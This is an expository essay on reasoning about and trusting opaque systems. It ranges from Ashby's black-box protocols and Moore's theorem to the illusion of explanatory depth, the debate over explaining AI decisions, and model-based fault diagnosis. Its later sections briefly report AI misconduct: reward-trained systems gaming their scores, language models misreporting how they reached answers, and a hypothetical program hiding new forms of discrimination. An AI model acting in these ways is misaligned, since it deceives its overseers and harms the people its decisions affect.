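# How Intelligent Systems Handle What They Do Not Understand, and When to Trust Opaque Machines

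## Black boxes, partial models and what can be learned from outside

People, animals and machines all deal with things they do not understand. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave two examples in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), an early textbook on control and communication in animals and machines. A child opens a door by turning the handle, without knowing about the latch inside. The same child learns to ride a bicycle and can see every link from pedal to wheel, but not the forces that hold the metal together. The child only needs to know that pushing the pedals turns the wheels. Ashby thought that all real objects, like the bicycle, have some workings that are hidden from view.

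One question, in the theory of intelligence, is how anything can reason and act well when it cannot explain some of what it depends on. A second, practical question is when people may reasonably rely on machines whose workings no person can follow. The same tools apply to both, because someone facing an opaque machine is in the same position as the child at the door. They have a history of what they did and what happened next, and perhaps a rough idea of part of the mechanism, and they must decide what to expect. The practical question also depends on the stakes, since a history that is enough to trust a door handle may be far too little to trust an aircraft.

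A black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. An abstraction is a description that keeps only the details needed for a given purpose. A subway map, for example, shows how stations connect but not how far apart they are. A partial model describes only some parts or features of a system. A mechanic who knows a car's brakes thoroughly but nothing about its electronics has a partial model of the car.

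Reliability is how often a process gives right results under stated conditions. A bathroom scale may be right 99 times in 100 on a tiled floor and badly wrong on carpet. The scale has not changed, but the figure measured on tile does not apply on carpet. A distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the conditions in which people tested a system and those in which they now use it. Reliance means acting on the assumption that a system will perform as needed, and trust is reliance without checking each result. Some philosophers also require that the trusted party be answerable for failure, so on their view a person can rely on a scale but cannot trust it.

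### What it means for a process to be opaque

Philosophers' usual definition of epistemic opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know all those elements.

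Opacity is therefore relative to an agent, and it makes little sense to ask whether a refrigerator is opaque without saying to whom. When Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applied the idea to language models, a reader objected that phones and refrigerators are just as mysterious to their owners. Schliesser answered that the relevant agent is the one responsible for the decision. He also adds a time limit to the definition, so that a system is opaque if that agent cannot survey its steps in time for this to be useful.

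"Beyond human comprehension" can mean at least three things, with different consequences. It may mean only that nobody has explained the process yet. Many equations in physics have no known exact solution, so scientists use computers to approximate the solutions. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued that if mathematicians one day found new functions that solved such equations, this would not change how the model relates to the world. Humphreys replied that it would, because exact solutions would remove the opacity between the model and its application.

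A process may also have too many steps for any person or team to go through, even if each step is as trivial as an addition or a comparison. A computer that performs a billion steps a second performs 3.6 trillion in an hour, and someone checking one step a second without sleep would need about 114,000 years to check them all. Humphreys mostly has this case in mind, and he counts it as essential opacity. But a person can still check any step they choose, check a sample of the steps, or build another machine to check them all.

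A process might be built on concepts that humans could not form, and then having every step would not help us understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and the physicist would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it. Physicists can do that because they already have the concepts. In a footnote, Humphreys raises the possibility of conceptual categories alien to humans and leaves open how far humans could come to understand them. It is hard to see how anyone would establish a real case, since we cannot tell at any given time whether humans are unable to form a concept or just have not formed it yet.

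In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that this focus on the person's limits is a mistake, because some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the person at all.

### Ashby's sealed box

The black box problem is how much someone can find out about a mechanism without opening it. Electrical engineers sometimes faced it literally, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide from outside whether to return it for repair or scrap it.

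Ashby gives his experimenter some controls to set and some dials to read, and assumes nothing else, not even skill. With no knowledge of the box, throwing a die to choose the next setting is as good a method as any. The experimenter ends up with a list of settings and readings in order of time, which Ashby calls a protocol. His example has two input settings, α and β, and four output readings, f, g, h and j. Here are its 17 steps, with each reading below the setting that went with it:

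| | Steps 1–5 | Steps 6–10 | Steps 11–15 | Steps 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | α α α α α | β β β α α | β α β β α | β α |
| Reading | g j f f f | f h h h j | f h j f h | j f |

To find the pattern, the experimenter looks at which reading follows each step. Setting β with reading f (βf) occurs at steps 6, 11 and 14, and the next reading is h each time. Sorting all 16 transitions this way gives a small table.

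| Input setting | Next reading after f | after g | after h | after j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | no observation | h | f |

No two transitions in the protocol conflict, so as far as it shows, the box is a determinate machine, meaning that the setting and the reading together determine the next reading. If βf had sometimes led to h and sometimes to j, the experimenter could have looked for another variable. A chemist, for example, may find that a system becomes predictable once traces of chloride are recorded. If no such variable could be found, the experimenter could have settled for predicting averages.

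The table only rearranges the protocol. Ashby generalizes this to all black boxes. Once the inputs and outputs are given, everything anyone can learn from the box comes from re-coding the protocol. The table doesn't show what β does at g. That reading appeared once, at the start, and no entry leads back to it, so the experimenter cannot return to it and find out. Ashby calls such states inaccessible. An extreme example is an enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. A milder one is an animal that learns, which psychologists deal with by taking a new animal.

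Even a complete table of how a black box responds to its inputs would not determine what is inside. Ashby describes two machines. In one, an input axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring while the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. In the other, a voltage drives an electrical circuit. If their parts are suitably matched and both start from rest, the same sequence of settings produces the same sequence of readings in both, however long the test runs. With the mechanisms hidden, no test can tell them apart. The two machines are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one relabelling of inputs and states turns one machine's table into the other's. Observation from outside can identify a machine only up to such a relabelling.

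Observing inputs and outputs cannot show which of two isomorphic mechanisms is inside a box, which is a hard limit on explaining it. The same equivalence can be convenient for an engineer who cannot test a wheel and spring because the wheel is too massive or does not exist yet. The engineer can build the equivalent circuit and measure that instead. Ashby warns, however, that an isomorphism may hold only over a certain range. If the axle turns far enough, the spring bends out of shape, and the circuit has no spring. The hidden difference then appears as a distribution shift, and a user who knew only the table of inputs and outputs would have had no warning.

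Some systems look alike only because the instrument is too poor to tell them apart. In *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, Fields (2012) describes an observer whose Geiger counter typically reads 3 at one metre from a certain cobalt source, and also at two metres from a caesium source with four times the activity. Readings at several measured distances might distinguish these sources, whereas further readings of the same dials would not distinguish the wheel from the circuit.

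### Simplifying a machine

A brain or an economy has far too many states for a table like Ashby's, so the observer has to treat many different states as one. When the simplified version still behaves like a machine, its relation to the full machine is a homomorphism, a many-to-one relabelling of states.

If every whole number is replaced by "even" or "odd", multiplication reduces to four facts: odd times odd is odd, and the other three combinations are even. These facts are a tiny part of the truth about multiplication, but they are enough to determine whether any product is even or odd. Ashby calls this knowledge partial but "complete within itself", which makes it an abstraction that works. The products 2×2=4, 2×4=8, 4×2=8 and 4×4=16 are just as true, but they form a partial model that fails after one step, because it gives 8 as a result and doesn't include 4×8.

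Whether an observer can merge some of a machine's states and still predict its behavior depends on the machine, and the observer has to find out. Ashby takes a machine with five states, in which a goes to e, b stays at b, c goes to a, d goes to b, and e stays at e. One observer cannot tell a from d, or b from e. Call the merged states K (a or d), L (c alone) and M (b or e). The machine always goes from K to M and from L to K, and once at M it stays there. This observer has lost detail but can still predict the next merged state perfectly. Another observer can distinguish only P (a, b or c) from Q (d or e). From P the machine goes to Q if it was at a, and otherwise stays in P, so the same machine looks erratic to this observer.

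So using coarse categories is not in itself a defect in a reasoner. An engineer who plans a bridge in girders and ignores the atoms is doing what the first observer does, and this works because of the nature of girders. The most extreme simplification merges every state into one, and the observer can then say only that the thing persists.

Someone who has a full table of how each of several boxes behaves, and knows how the boxes connect, can work out the behaviour of the whole. With only a partial model, guesses about the whole based on its parts can be badly wrong. For example, physical chemists spent years looking for what makes a rubber molecule contract, but a single molecule does not contract when stretched and released. Rubber contracts because its many molecules jostle one another out of their longest positions.

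### Hidden states look like memory

An observer who finds a machine erratic can sometimes predict it by taking its earlier inputs into account. Ashby imagines a box with two interacting parts, A and Z, which share an input. A shows a certain behaviour whenever the input is α and Z is in state y. An observer who can see Z can predict the behaviour without knowing the box's history. To a second observer, who cannot see Z, α seems to produce the behaviour only sometimes. But Z is in state y exactly when the previous input was μ, so the second observer can predict the behaviour just as well by expecting it whenever α follows μ.

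The observer who cannot see Z will say that the box has a memory, and the one who can see it will deny this. Ashby sides with neither, because one is describing a system that includes Z and the other a system that leaves it out. An observer appeals to "memory" when part of the system's present state is hidden. Ashby gives the example of a visitor who sees a friend's dog rush to a corner and cringe as a car goes by. The behaviour makes no sense to the visitor until the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months ago. The friend has to refer to the past because neither of them can see the present state of the dog's brain.

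This is awkward for anyone who tests machines, because a tester who tries α many times, but never immediately after μ, will not see the behaviour.

### Why no test is long enough

A machine's behavior can depend on a history of any length. Edward F. Moore proved in 1956 that, for this reason, no experiment can identify a completely unknown machine. His theorem, which Fields restates, concerns machines with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given exactly the same results but would differ from the original in some further experiment. The experimenter's table might therefore describe all of a small machine or only part of a larger one.

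For example, a box might have two buttons, 0 and 1, and a lamp. In one version, the box is a dud and the lamp never lights. In another, it contains a combination lock with the code 1011. The lock has four states, which count the correct digits so far. A wrong press returns it to the start, as does the fourth correct press, which also lights the lamp.

| Correct digits so far | Press 0 | Press 1 |
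|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark, go to 0 | dark, go to 1 |
| 1 | dark, go to 2 | dark, go to 0 |
| 2 | dark, go to 0 | dark, go to 3 |
| 3 | dark, go to 0 | lamp lights, go to 0 |

From the starting state, all 14 sequences of one, two or three button presses leave the lamps in both boxes dark, as do 15 of the 16 sequences of four presses. The exception, 1011, lights the lamp in only one box. In general, a lock whose code has n+1 digits behaves like the dud on every test of up to n presses, and differs on exactly one of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ tests of length n+1. A million presses without a light therefore do not rule out a code of a million and one digits.

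Fields argues that finite observation can establish the minimum number of states a machine has, but never the maximum. He does not think this is a problem for ordinary science, which can go on building and testing models, but an observer cannot claim to know that such a model is complete.

One added assumption restores identification, namely a bound on the number of states. Suppose the experimenter knows that the box has at most m states, and can return it to its starting state before each test or take a fresh copy. Then trying every sequence of 2m−1 presses is enough. To see why, lay any two candidate machines side by side, so that there are at most 2m states between them. Sort these states into groups by how they respond to one press, then sort them again by their responses to two presses, and so on. Each added press either splits some group or splits none, and once an added press splits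 none, no longer test will split any. Since 2m states cannot form more than 2m groups, the splitting is over by 2m−1 presses. If the two starting states are still in the same group at that point, the candidates will behave alike for ever. (The wheel and the circuit remain indistinguishable, of course. The experimenter has identified the behaviour.)

The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of states. With two buttons and m states, the method takes 2²ᵐ⁻¹ tests, which is 128 for four states, 524,288 for ten, and about 550 billion for twenty. Better plans need fewer tests, but locks set a minimum for every plan. A lock with twenty states can have any one of 1,048,576 twenty-digit codes. Each button press can complete at most one code, so ruling them all out takes at least 1,048,576 presses, and each additional state doubles that minimum. Three hundred bits of computer memory allow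 about 2×10⁹⁰ states.

The bound itself has to come from knowing how the box was built, from physics, or from looking inside the box, because testing yields only lower limits. Researchers can now see part of what happens inside neural networks.

Reliability is a more modest goal, and testing can establish it. If a tester presses the buttons at random a million times and the lamp stays dark, that is good evidence that it rarely lights under random pressing, but no evidence about what happens when someone who knows the code presses them.

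### Does good control require a model?

If tests can't settle what is inside a black box, we might infer it from how well the box performs, since anything that handles its surroundings well may have to contain a model of them. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, offered a proof of this and concluded that the brain must model its environment.

Conant and Ashby consider a system in which events S occur with fixed probabilities, a regulator that responds with events R, and an outcome Z that S and R jointly determine. For a thermostat, S is the weather, R is the heater setting and Z is the room temperature. The less the outcome varies, the better the regulation. They measure this variation by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes spread out. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small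 as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a function h from S to R, which means it has one fixed response to each event in the system.

To prove this, suppose that in cold weather an optimal regulator sometimes uses one setting and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different temperatures. Shifting a little probability towards the setting whose temperature is already the more common of the two would make the outcomes more lopsided and lower their entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only among responses that lead to the same outcome. Keeping just one of those responses for each event leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the response a function h of the event.

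Conant and Ashby's proof is valid, but their definition of a model is very loose. They call the regulator a model because h maps the system's events to the regulator's actions, and h can discard most of the detail in those events. A card that reads "cold: heat; mild: off; hot: cool" qualifies. If a single setting gives the same outcome in all weathers, h may assign that setting to every event, and then a regulator that ignores the weather counts as a model of it. John Wentworth, a researcher whose objection appears in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. In his view, the claim is false if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. The entropy standard is also odd because, according to the same explanation,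 a thermostat that held a room at one useless temperature would meet it.

The word "every" in the title is also too strong, as Conant and Ashby partly concede. Their theorem allows for optimal regulators that are not models, which they dismiss as unnecessarily complex. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version that covers every good regulator, but in which the model is supplied by an outside observer, who can interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as inputs arrive. This model may be trivial. Ashby's own definitions also allowed trivial models. In an exercise in his 1956 book, he asks to what degree the Rock of Gibraltar is a model of the brain. By his definition the answer must be the lowest possible degree, because the two match only when all the states of each are merged into one, so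 that each simply persists.

The internal model principle, a control engineering theorem that Francis and Wonham established in the mid-1970s, supports rather more of the title. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states it, a controller that regulates perfectly against a whole class of disturbances must contain a subsystem that reproduces the dynamics behind them. For example, a linear controller needs a component that adds up past error to regulate perfectly against a steady push. This component is a real internal model, but only of the disturbance, and the theorem applies only to perfect regulation.

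People still cite the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper without the theorem's qualifications. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the use of the theorem as evidence that machines are conscious, but fully accepts that regulation requires internal models. That is more than Conant and Ashby proved, if a model is anything richer than the mapping h. Researchers have to establish separately for each trained agent whether it has a model of its world in that richer sense, and good performance alone is not enough to show that it does.

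## How people use devices and experts they do not understand

Almost everyone can work a zip fastener and a flush toilet, but few people could explain either. The slider of a zip has a Y-shaped channel that brings the two rows of teeth together at an angle, so that the bump on each tooth drops into the hollow of one opposite. When the slider moves the other way, a wedge at the fork of the Y pushes the teeth apart. In a common type of toilet, the handle lifts a flap, and water rushes from the tank into the bowl and over the bend in the pipe behind it. Once the bend is full, it acts as a siphon and empties the bowl until air gets in. As the water in the tank drops, a float sinks with it and opens a valve that refills the tank. The valve shuts when the float rises back to its old level.

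Someone can use a toilet for years knowing only that pushing the handle flushes it. That abstraction is no longer enough when the toilet won't stop running. The outcome then depends on whether the owner realises how little they know and knows whom to call.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overrate how well they understand such devices. Yale University psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found this in experiments published in 2002 and named it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of who is prone to the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as a zip and a can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next, they tried to answer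 a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of everyday objects lower after trying to explain how they worked. Steven Sloman, a psychologist at Brown University, told Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone* that first ratings for zips, toilets and ballpoint pens averaged around the middle of the scale. People had therefore claimed a reasonable understanding rather than expertise, and then found that they could not give an explanation to match.

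Adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately, according to Mills and Keil (2004) in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, so the participants were not just overconfident in general. Ratings fell much less for facts, such as capital cities, and for narratives, such as film plots, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report no fall for procedures, such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil attributed part of the difference to how easily people can check themselves. Someone trying to name the capital of Peru knows at once whether a name comes to mind, but it is harder to tell when an explanation is complete. People can also work out a good deal about a device while looking at its parts, and may mistake this for knowledge they hold in memory.

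Some of the fall in ratings may occur because participants misread the first question, as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suggest. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how this could happen. "How does this work?" can be a request for the mechanism or for instructions, so someone asked about a zip may be rating their ability to use one. Misreading can hardly explain the whole fall, though, because it shrank but did not disappear when Rozenblit and Keil warned people that they would be tested, according to the Skeptophilia blog post *The illusion of understanding* (2015).

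The basic result has held up. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* found the same fall for political policies, in a much larger sample than earlier studies. Researchers had also found that people who discovered they could not explain a policy took more moderate views of it, but that finding has not replicated consistently.

### Other people's understanding

Sloman and his colleague Nathaniel Rabb thought that people also fail to separate what they know from what others know. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (Sloman and Rabb, 2016) tested this with made-up natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system that rained helium, so that no participant could know anything about them. Participants read either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that scientists did not yet understand it. They never read an explanation, yet they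 rated their own understanding higher when they had read that scientists understood the phenomenon.

The first of the four experiments had 69 participants. Brown University (2016) described the effect as small but consistent, and ratings were low in both conditions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too* gives one average of 1.90, near the bottom of the scale, for people who had read that scientists understood. In the second experiment, the effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so people seem to need some prospect of access to what the expert knows. *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, by Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, also found the effect in China, which suggests that it is not limited to individualistic societies. However, Sloman worked on both studies, so this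 is not an independent replication.

These participants may not have been making a mistake. Someone who can look up an explanation is better placed than someone who can't, and the participants' ratings may partly reflect that. The problem arises when they have to act before they can look anything up, or when the source can explain less than they assume. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI systems strengthen the illusion of understanding by making answers so easy to get, and predicts that it will grow.

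Keil's later work explains why people still manage so well. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) describes ordinary people as having a skeleton of expectations about how things work, which they add to by judging who knows the rest. *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Keil, Stein and colleagues, 2008) credits adults with a strong sense of who knows what, which they use to find the right expert. A homeowner who cannot explain a siphon still knows to call a plumber for a running toilet and an electrician for a flickering light. Scientists may rely on others in a similar way. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) attributes much of the success of science to researchers' skill in drawing on other people's understanding.

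### What a mind can do with partial knowledge

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought that minds cope with partial knowledge by keeping several versions of it. In a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) argues that someone who understands a thing in only one way scarcely understands it, because they have no alternative when that way fails. His main example is judging distance. Knowing the size of a chair lets people judge its distance by how large it looks, but this method misleads them if the chair is a toy. Comparing the images in the two eyes still works for a toy chair, although some people cannot do it. Focusing the eye works only at close range, and haze helps only on some days. People hardly ever walk into doors, because when one method fails, another usually works.

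Having many methods is of little use if each switch means starting again. Minsky therefore supposes that the brain links corresponding parts of its different descriptions, an arrangement he calls a panalogy. The seat of a chair is both the part that the legs hold up and the part that takes a sitter's weight, so someone thinking about carpentry can move to thinking about comfort without having to find the seat again. This is a guess about how the brain is built, which Minsky supports with everyday examples rather than experiments. A person also has to notice that one description has failed before switching to another, and people who overrate what they know, as in the illusion of explanatory depth, may notice late.

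The philosopher John Woods sorts knowledge into grades, the first of which involves very little understanding. Many people, for example, know that E = mc² is true but could not say what it means. Woods calls this anselmian knowledge, after the medieval theologian Anselm of Canterbury, who said that he believed in order to understand. The next grade is tacit knowledge, such as that of a mathematician who once mastered a proof and could not now write it out, but finds it easy on seeing it again. Above this is semantic knowledge, where the person grasps what they know and can state it.

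Woods argues that learners cannot do without the first grade. A student who reads in a set theory textbook that ordinary mathematics rests on a list of axioms known as ZFC must accept this before knowing what the axioms are, or they will have a hard time learning any set theory. For Woods, such acceptance can count as knowledge. He holds that a true belief is knowledge if a person's belief-forming equipment is working properly and produced the belief from good information, even if the person cannot justify it. Philosophers who require a justification would still ask what justifies the student's belief.

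In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature contraction of the ventricles. He argues that a patient can rationally believe a cardiologist's diagnosis because the patient has reasons to think that the cardiologist has reasons for it, even if the patient could not follow those reasons. A patient who insisted on weighing the evidence without help would probably form worse beliefs.

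The patient's own reasons are facts about the doctor, such as a medical licence, a good record and no apparent motive to lie. Hardwig's argument is therefore only as strong as people's ability to judge experts. It also assumes that someone at the end of the chain of dependence has the evidence and can assess it. If the doctor is passing on the output of an opaque program, nobody may be able to explain that output, and the best available reason to believe it may be that the program has usually been right. Philosophers disagree about whether trust in science also requires a person who can answer for the result.

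### The charge of a double standard

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that human decision-makers could not meet this standard. A judge can give reasons for disbelieving a witness but cannot describe the mental process behind that judgment, and courts of appeal are reluctant to overturn such findings. Society accepts the judge's reasons as good enough. If a machine can give reasons of the same quality, Zerilli and colleagues argue, it is unfair to demand an account of its inner workings as well, particularly if the demand keeps a more accurate system out of use.

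Zerilli and colleagues think machines can often give such reasons. A car insurer's program might show a customer how much age and night driving counted towards the price, and that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to be stricter when the stakes are higher, whether a person or a machine is deciding. The one exception they allow is that regulators could ask more of machines that had become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

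The argument relies on evidence that the reasons people give are poor guides to what influenced them. The classic source, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), reviews experiments in which people failed to report what had affected their judgements or behaviour. In one, passers-by judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, and preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that they explain themselves by picking a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

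Researchers still disagree about how much the stockings study proves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the study rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal. Perhaps the last pair people handled really did feel smoother. "It felt smoother" would then be an honest and accurate report of their reason, even though the pair's position caused the feeling and nobody could have discovered that cause by introspection. But such a report does not help someone who wants to know why they were refused a loan. If the applicant's clothes made the loan officer feel that the application was weak, the officer's sincere account of its weaknesses will leave out the clothes.

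### What people offer that machines may not

One reply to the charge of a double standard is that people know roughly what to expect from one another. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines may be as transparent as people, but says that their opacity hides something different. Human minds evolved slowly in similar surroundings, so their hidden processes are much the same from person to person and tend to fail in known ways. AI systems learn from different data, with different goals, and change quickly. Hill's extreme example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, which no judge would decide to do. His more ordinary example is a program that finds new forms of racial discrimination and new ways to hide them.

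Some of this familiarity is an illusion. Young (2022) reports on work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think that people worry less about opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. Hill's argument doesn't depend on that belief being true, only on human failures falling within a known range. He concedes that a single, slowly changing kind of AI might earn the same confidence if people observed it for long enough. A program that stayed the same for ten years and decided a million cases would have a longer record than any judge. But an update or a distribution shift may make that record a poor guide. Copies of a program also share the same faults, whereas a hundred loan officers have different prejudices, some of which cancel out.

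A second advantage of people is that others can question them. Nisbett and Wilson's results make this look less valuable, since people's answers about why they acted may be wrong. Some philosophers respond that giving a reason also creates a commitment. A manager who turns down an applicant for lack of experience will face complaints if the next person hired has none, and so has a motive to apply that reason from then on. Lack of experience may therefore become a real reason for later decisions even if it wasn't for the first.

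Some experimental evidence supports this. Petter Johansson and colleagues had participants choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice the swap and explained why they had chosen the face in the photograph they were given. When they chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended, so their reasons predicted the later choice fairly well even though they did not explain the first.

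This often does not carry over to machines. Many systems rely on a second program for explanations, which infers what mattered from the first program's inputs and outputs. Suppose a program that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. The second program may cite age, and the first will keep using ethnicity until a person finds the error. A language model that explains its own answer is an intermediate case. The explanation becomes part of the text the model is working from, so it can affect later answers in the same conversation, but usually not in the next one. Such models have also misreported how they did simple arithmetic.

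On the other hand, people can test a machine in ways they cannot test a person. The experimenters could not have wiped a shopper's memory and shown her the same stockings in a different order. In terms of Ashby's sealed box, she is like the animal that learns during the experiment and so cannot be reset. An auditor can usually reset a program and run it again with one fact in the case changed. If changing only an applicant's ethnicity changes the decision, the auditor has learned something about that case that no interview with a loan officer could reliably establish, though the auditor still has to think of the right fact to change.

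People, unlike machines, can also be punished. The threat of losing a licence encourages doctors to be careful. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people need this threat because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines have no such motives. Their argument is less convincing for systems that learn from rewards, which can come to do whatever earns a high score, even if their designers didn't want it. The law can instead make the manufacturer or the hospital pay for a machine's errors, which gives them a reason to look for faults and compensates the people harmed. This works only if the errors are discovered and the law is clear about who is liable.

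The comparison with people also leaves out that engineers can find and replace a faulty part in a machine, which they cannot do with a judge. This is a good reason to ask for more than the machine's stated reasons. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX on Lion Air Flight 610 crashed and killed all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor led the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. An explanation of the kind people give for their decisions would be that the software calculated that the nose was too high and tried to lower it. This is correct but of little use to an engineer who has to prevent the next crash and needs to know that the software relied on a single sensor. Zerilli and colleagues were mainly concerned with decisions such as loans and parole, and could fairly say that an accident investigation has a different purpose, but programs that make those decisions can have faulty parts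 too.

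## Diagnosing a circuit when a part fails in an unknown way

Engineers looking for a faulty part usually know what each part should do, but not what the broken one is doing instead, and nobody has a complete list of the ways things break. In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers worked out how a program could find the fault using only a description of the working machine. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presented one such program, the general diagnostic engine. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) independently gave a logical theory of the same method.

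Both papers use a small circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders. The middle multiplier, M2, feeds both adders.

| Part | What it should do | Correct output | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 × 2 | 6 | – |
| M2 | 2 × 3 | 6 | – |
| M3 | 2 × 3 | 6 | – |
| A1 | add M1 and M2 | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | add M2 and M3 | 12 | 12 |

### Finding the suspects

The program begins by looking for conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working. If M1, M2 and A1 were all working, A1 would output 6 + 6 = 12. It outputs 10, so at least one of those three is broken.

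A2's reading is correct, but it leads to another conflict. If M1 and A1 are working, M1 puts out 6, and since A1 reads 10, M2 must be putting out 4. If M3 and A2 are working too, M3 puts out 6 and A2 should read 10. It reads 12, so at least one of M1, A1, M3 and A2 is broken. The program works out M2's output backwards from A1's reading, so it doesn't need to assume anything about how M2 works.

A diagnosis has to include at least one part from every conflict. Reiter proved that the diagnoses that assume no unnecessary faults are exactly the sets that meet this condition and would fail it if any part were removed. A1 and M1 are in both conflicts, so each is a diagnosis by itself. M2 is only in the conflict {M1, M2, A1}, so a diagnosis that includes it also needs a part from {M1, A1, M3, A2}. Since M1 and A1 are each enough alone, that part must be M3 or A2, which gives the diagnoses {M2,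 M3} and {M2, A2}.

| Broken parts | What they must be doing |
|---|---|
| A1 | adding 6 and 6 to get 10 |
| M1 | putting out 4 |
| M2 and M3 | putting out 4 and 8 |
| M2 and A2 | M2 puts out 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 to get 12 |

The program works out the right-hand column from the readings and the behavior of the parts that still work, so nobody has to tell it in advance that a multiplier can turn 2 × 3 into 4.

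Each of the five parts either works or is broken, which gives 32 combinations. The two readings rule out only five of them: no fault, M2 alone, M3 alone, A2 alone, and M3 with A2. The other 27 remain possible because a broken part may still give the correct output on these inputs. Each of the 27 contains at least one of the four minimal diagnoses, so the program can store only those four.

If each part has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the rest, a given single fault is 99 times as probable as a given pair. The pair's errors would also have to cancel out at A2, which makes the pair even less likely. The most likely faults are therefore A1 and M1, and the best next step is to measure the wire between them. A reading of 4 would show that M1 is broken and would explain everything. A reading of 6 would remove M1 from the minimal diagnoses and leave A1 as the most likely fault. The program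 chooses the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty about which parts are broken. It calculates that uncertainty as entropy, the measure of spread that Conant and Ashby used for regulators.

### Withdrawing an assumption

In Reiter's version, the description of the circuit includes a sentence saying that if a multiplier is not abnormal, its output is the product of its inputs. It also includes, for each part, the assumption that the part is not abnormal. When the readings contradict the description, the program withdraws as few of these assumptions as it can to remove the contradiction.

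Once the program withdraws the assumption about M1, the sentence about multipliers no longer restricts M1's output, which could be 4, 7 or any other number. M1 is now a black box, but the rest of the model is intact. The program still knows which wires lead to M1 and what the other parts do, and can use both to work out what M1 must be putting out.

The program can only withdraw assumptions that someone has written down. If a drop of solder joins two wires, no part has failed, but a program that assumes the wiring is correct will still search the parts for the fault. De Kleer and Williams note that the absence of short circuits can be included as an assumption, but a person has to think of it. Their program also assumes that a measured value stays the same, which excludes faults that come and go. In *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, published the same year, Hamscher and Davis (1987)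 regarded simple, unchanging devices as a largely solved problem. They thought the remaining difficulty lay in devices that are complicated or change over time, and in parts that fail in ways the programs' hypotheses do not cover.

### Adding the known ways to fail

Engineers often do know something about how parts fail, and ignoring it seems wasteful. De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990), in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, examine what happens when a program uses this knowledge. In their example, two inverters sit in a row, and an input of 0 produces an output of 1. Each inverter should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the output should match the input. A program with no knowledge of how inverters fail can conclude only that one or both are broken.

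Now suppose that inverters fail in only two ways: the output sticks at 0, or the input passes straight through. If the second inverter is broken and outputs 1, it must be passing on a 1 from the first. But the first inverter has an input of 0, so it would output 0 if it were broken in either way. The two therefore cannot both be broken. Knowing how inverters fail lets the program rule out a combination that it could not rule out before, and predict what a broken part will do next.

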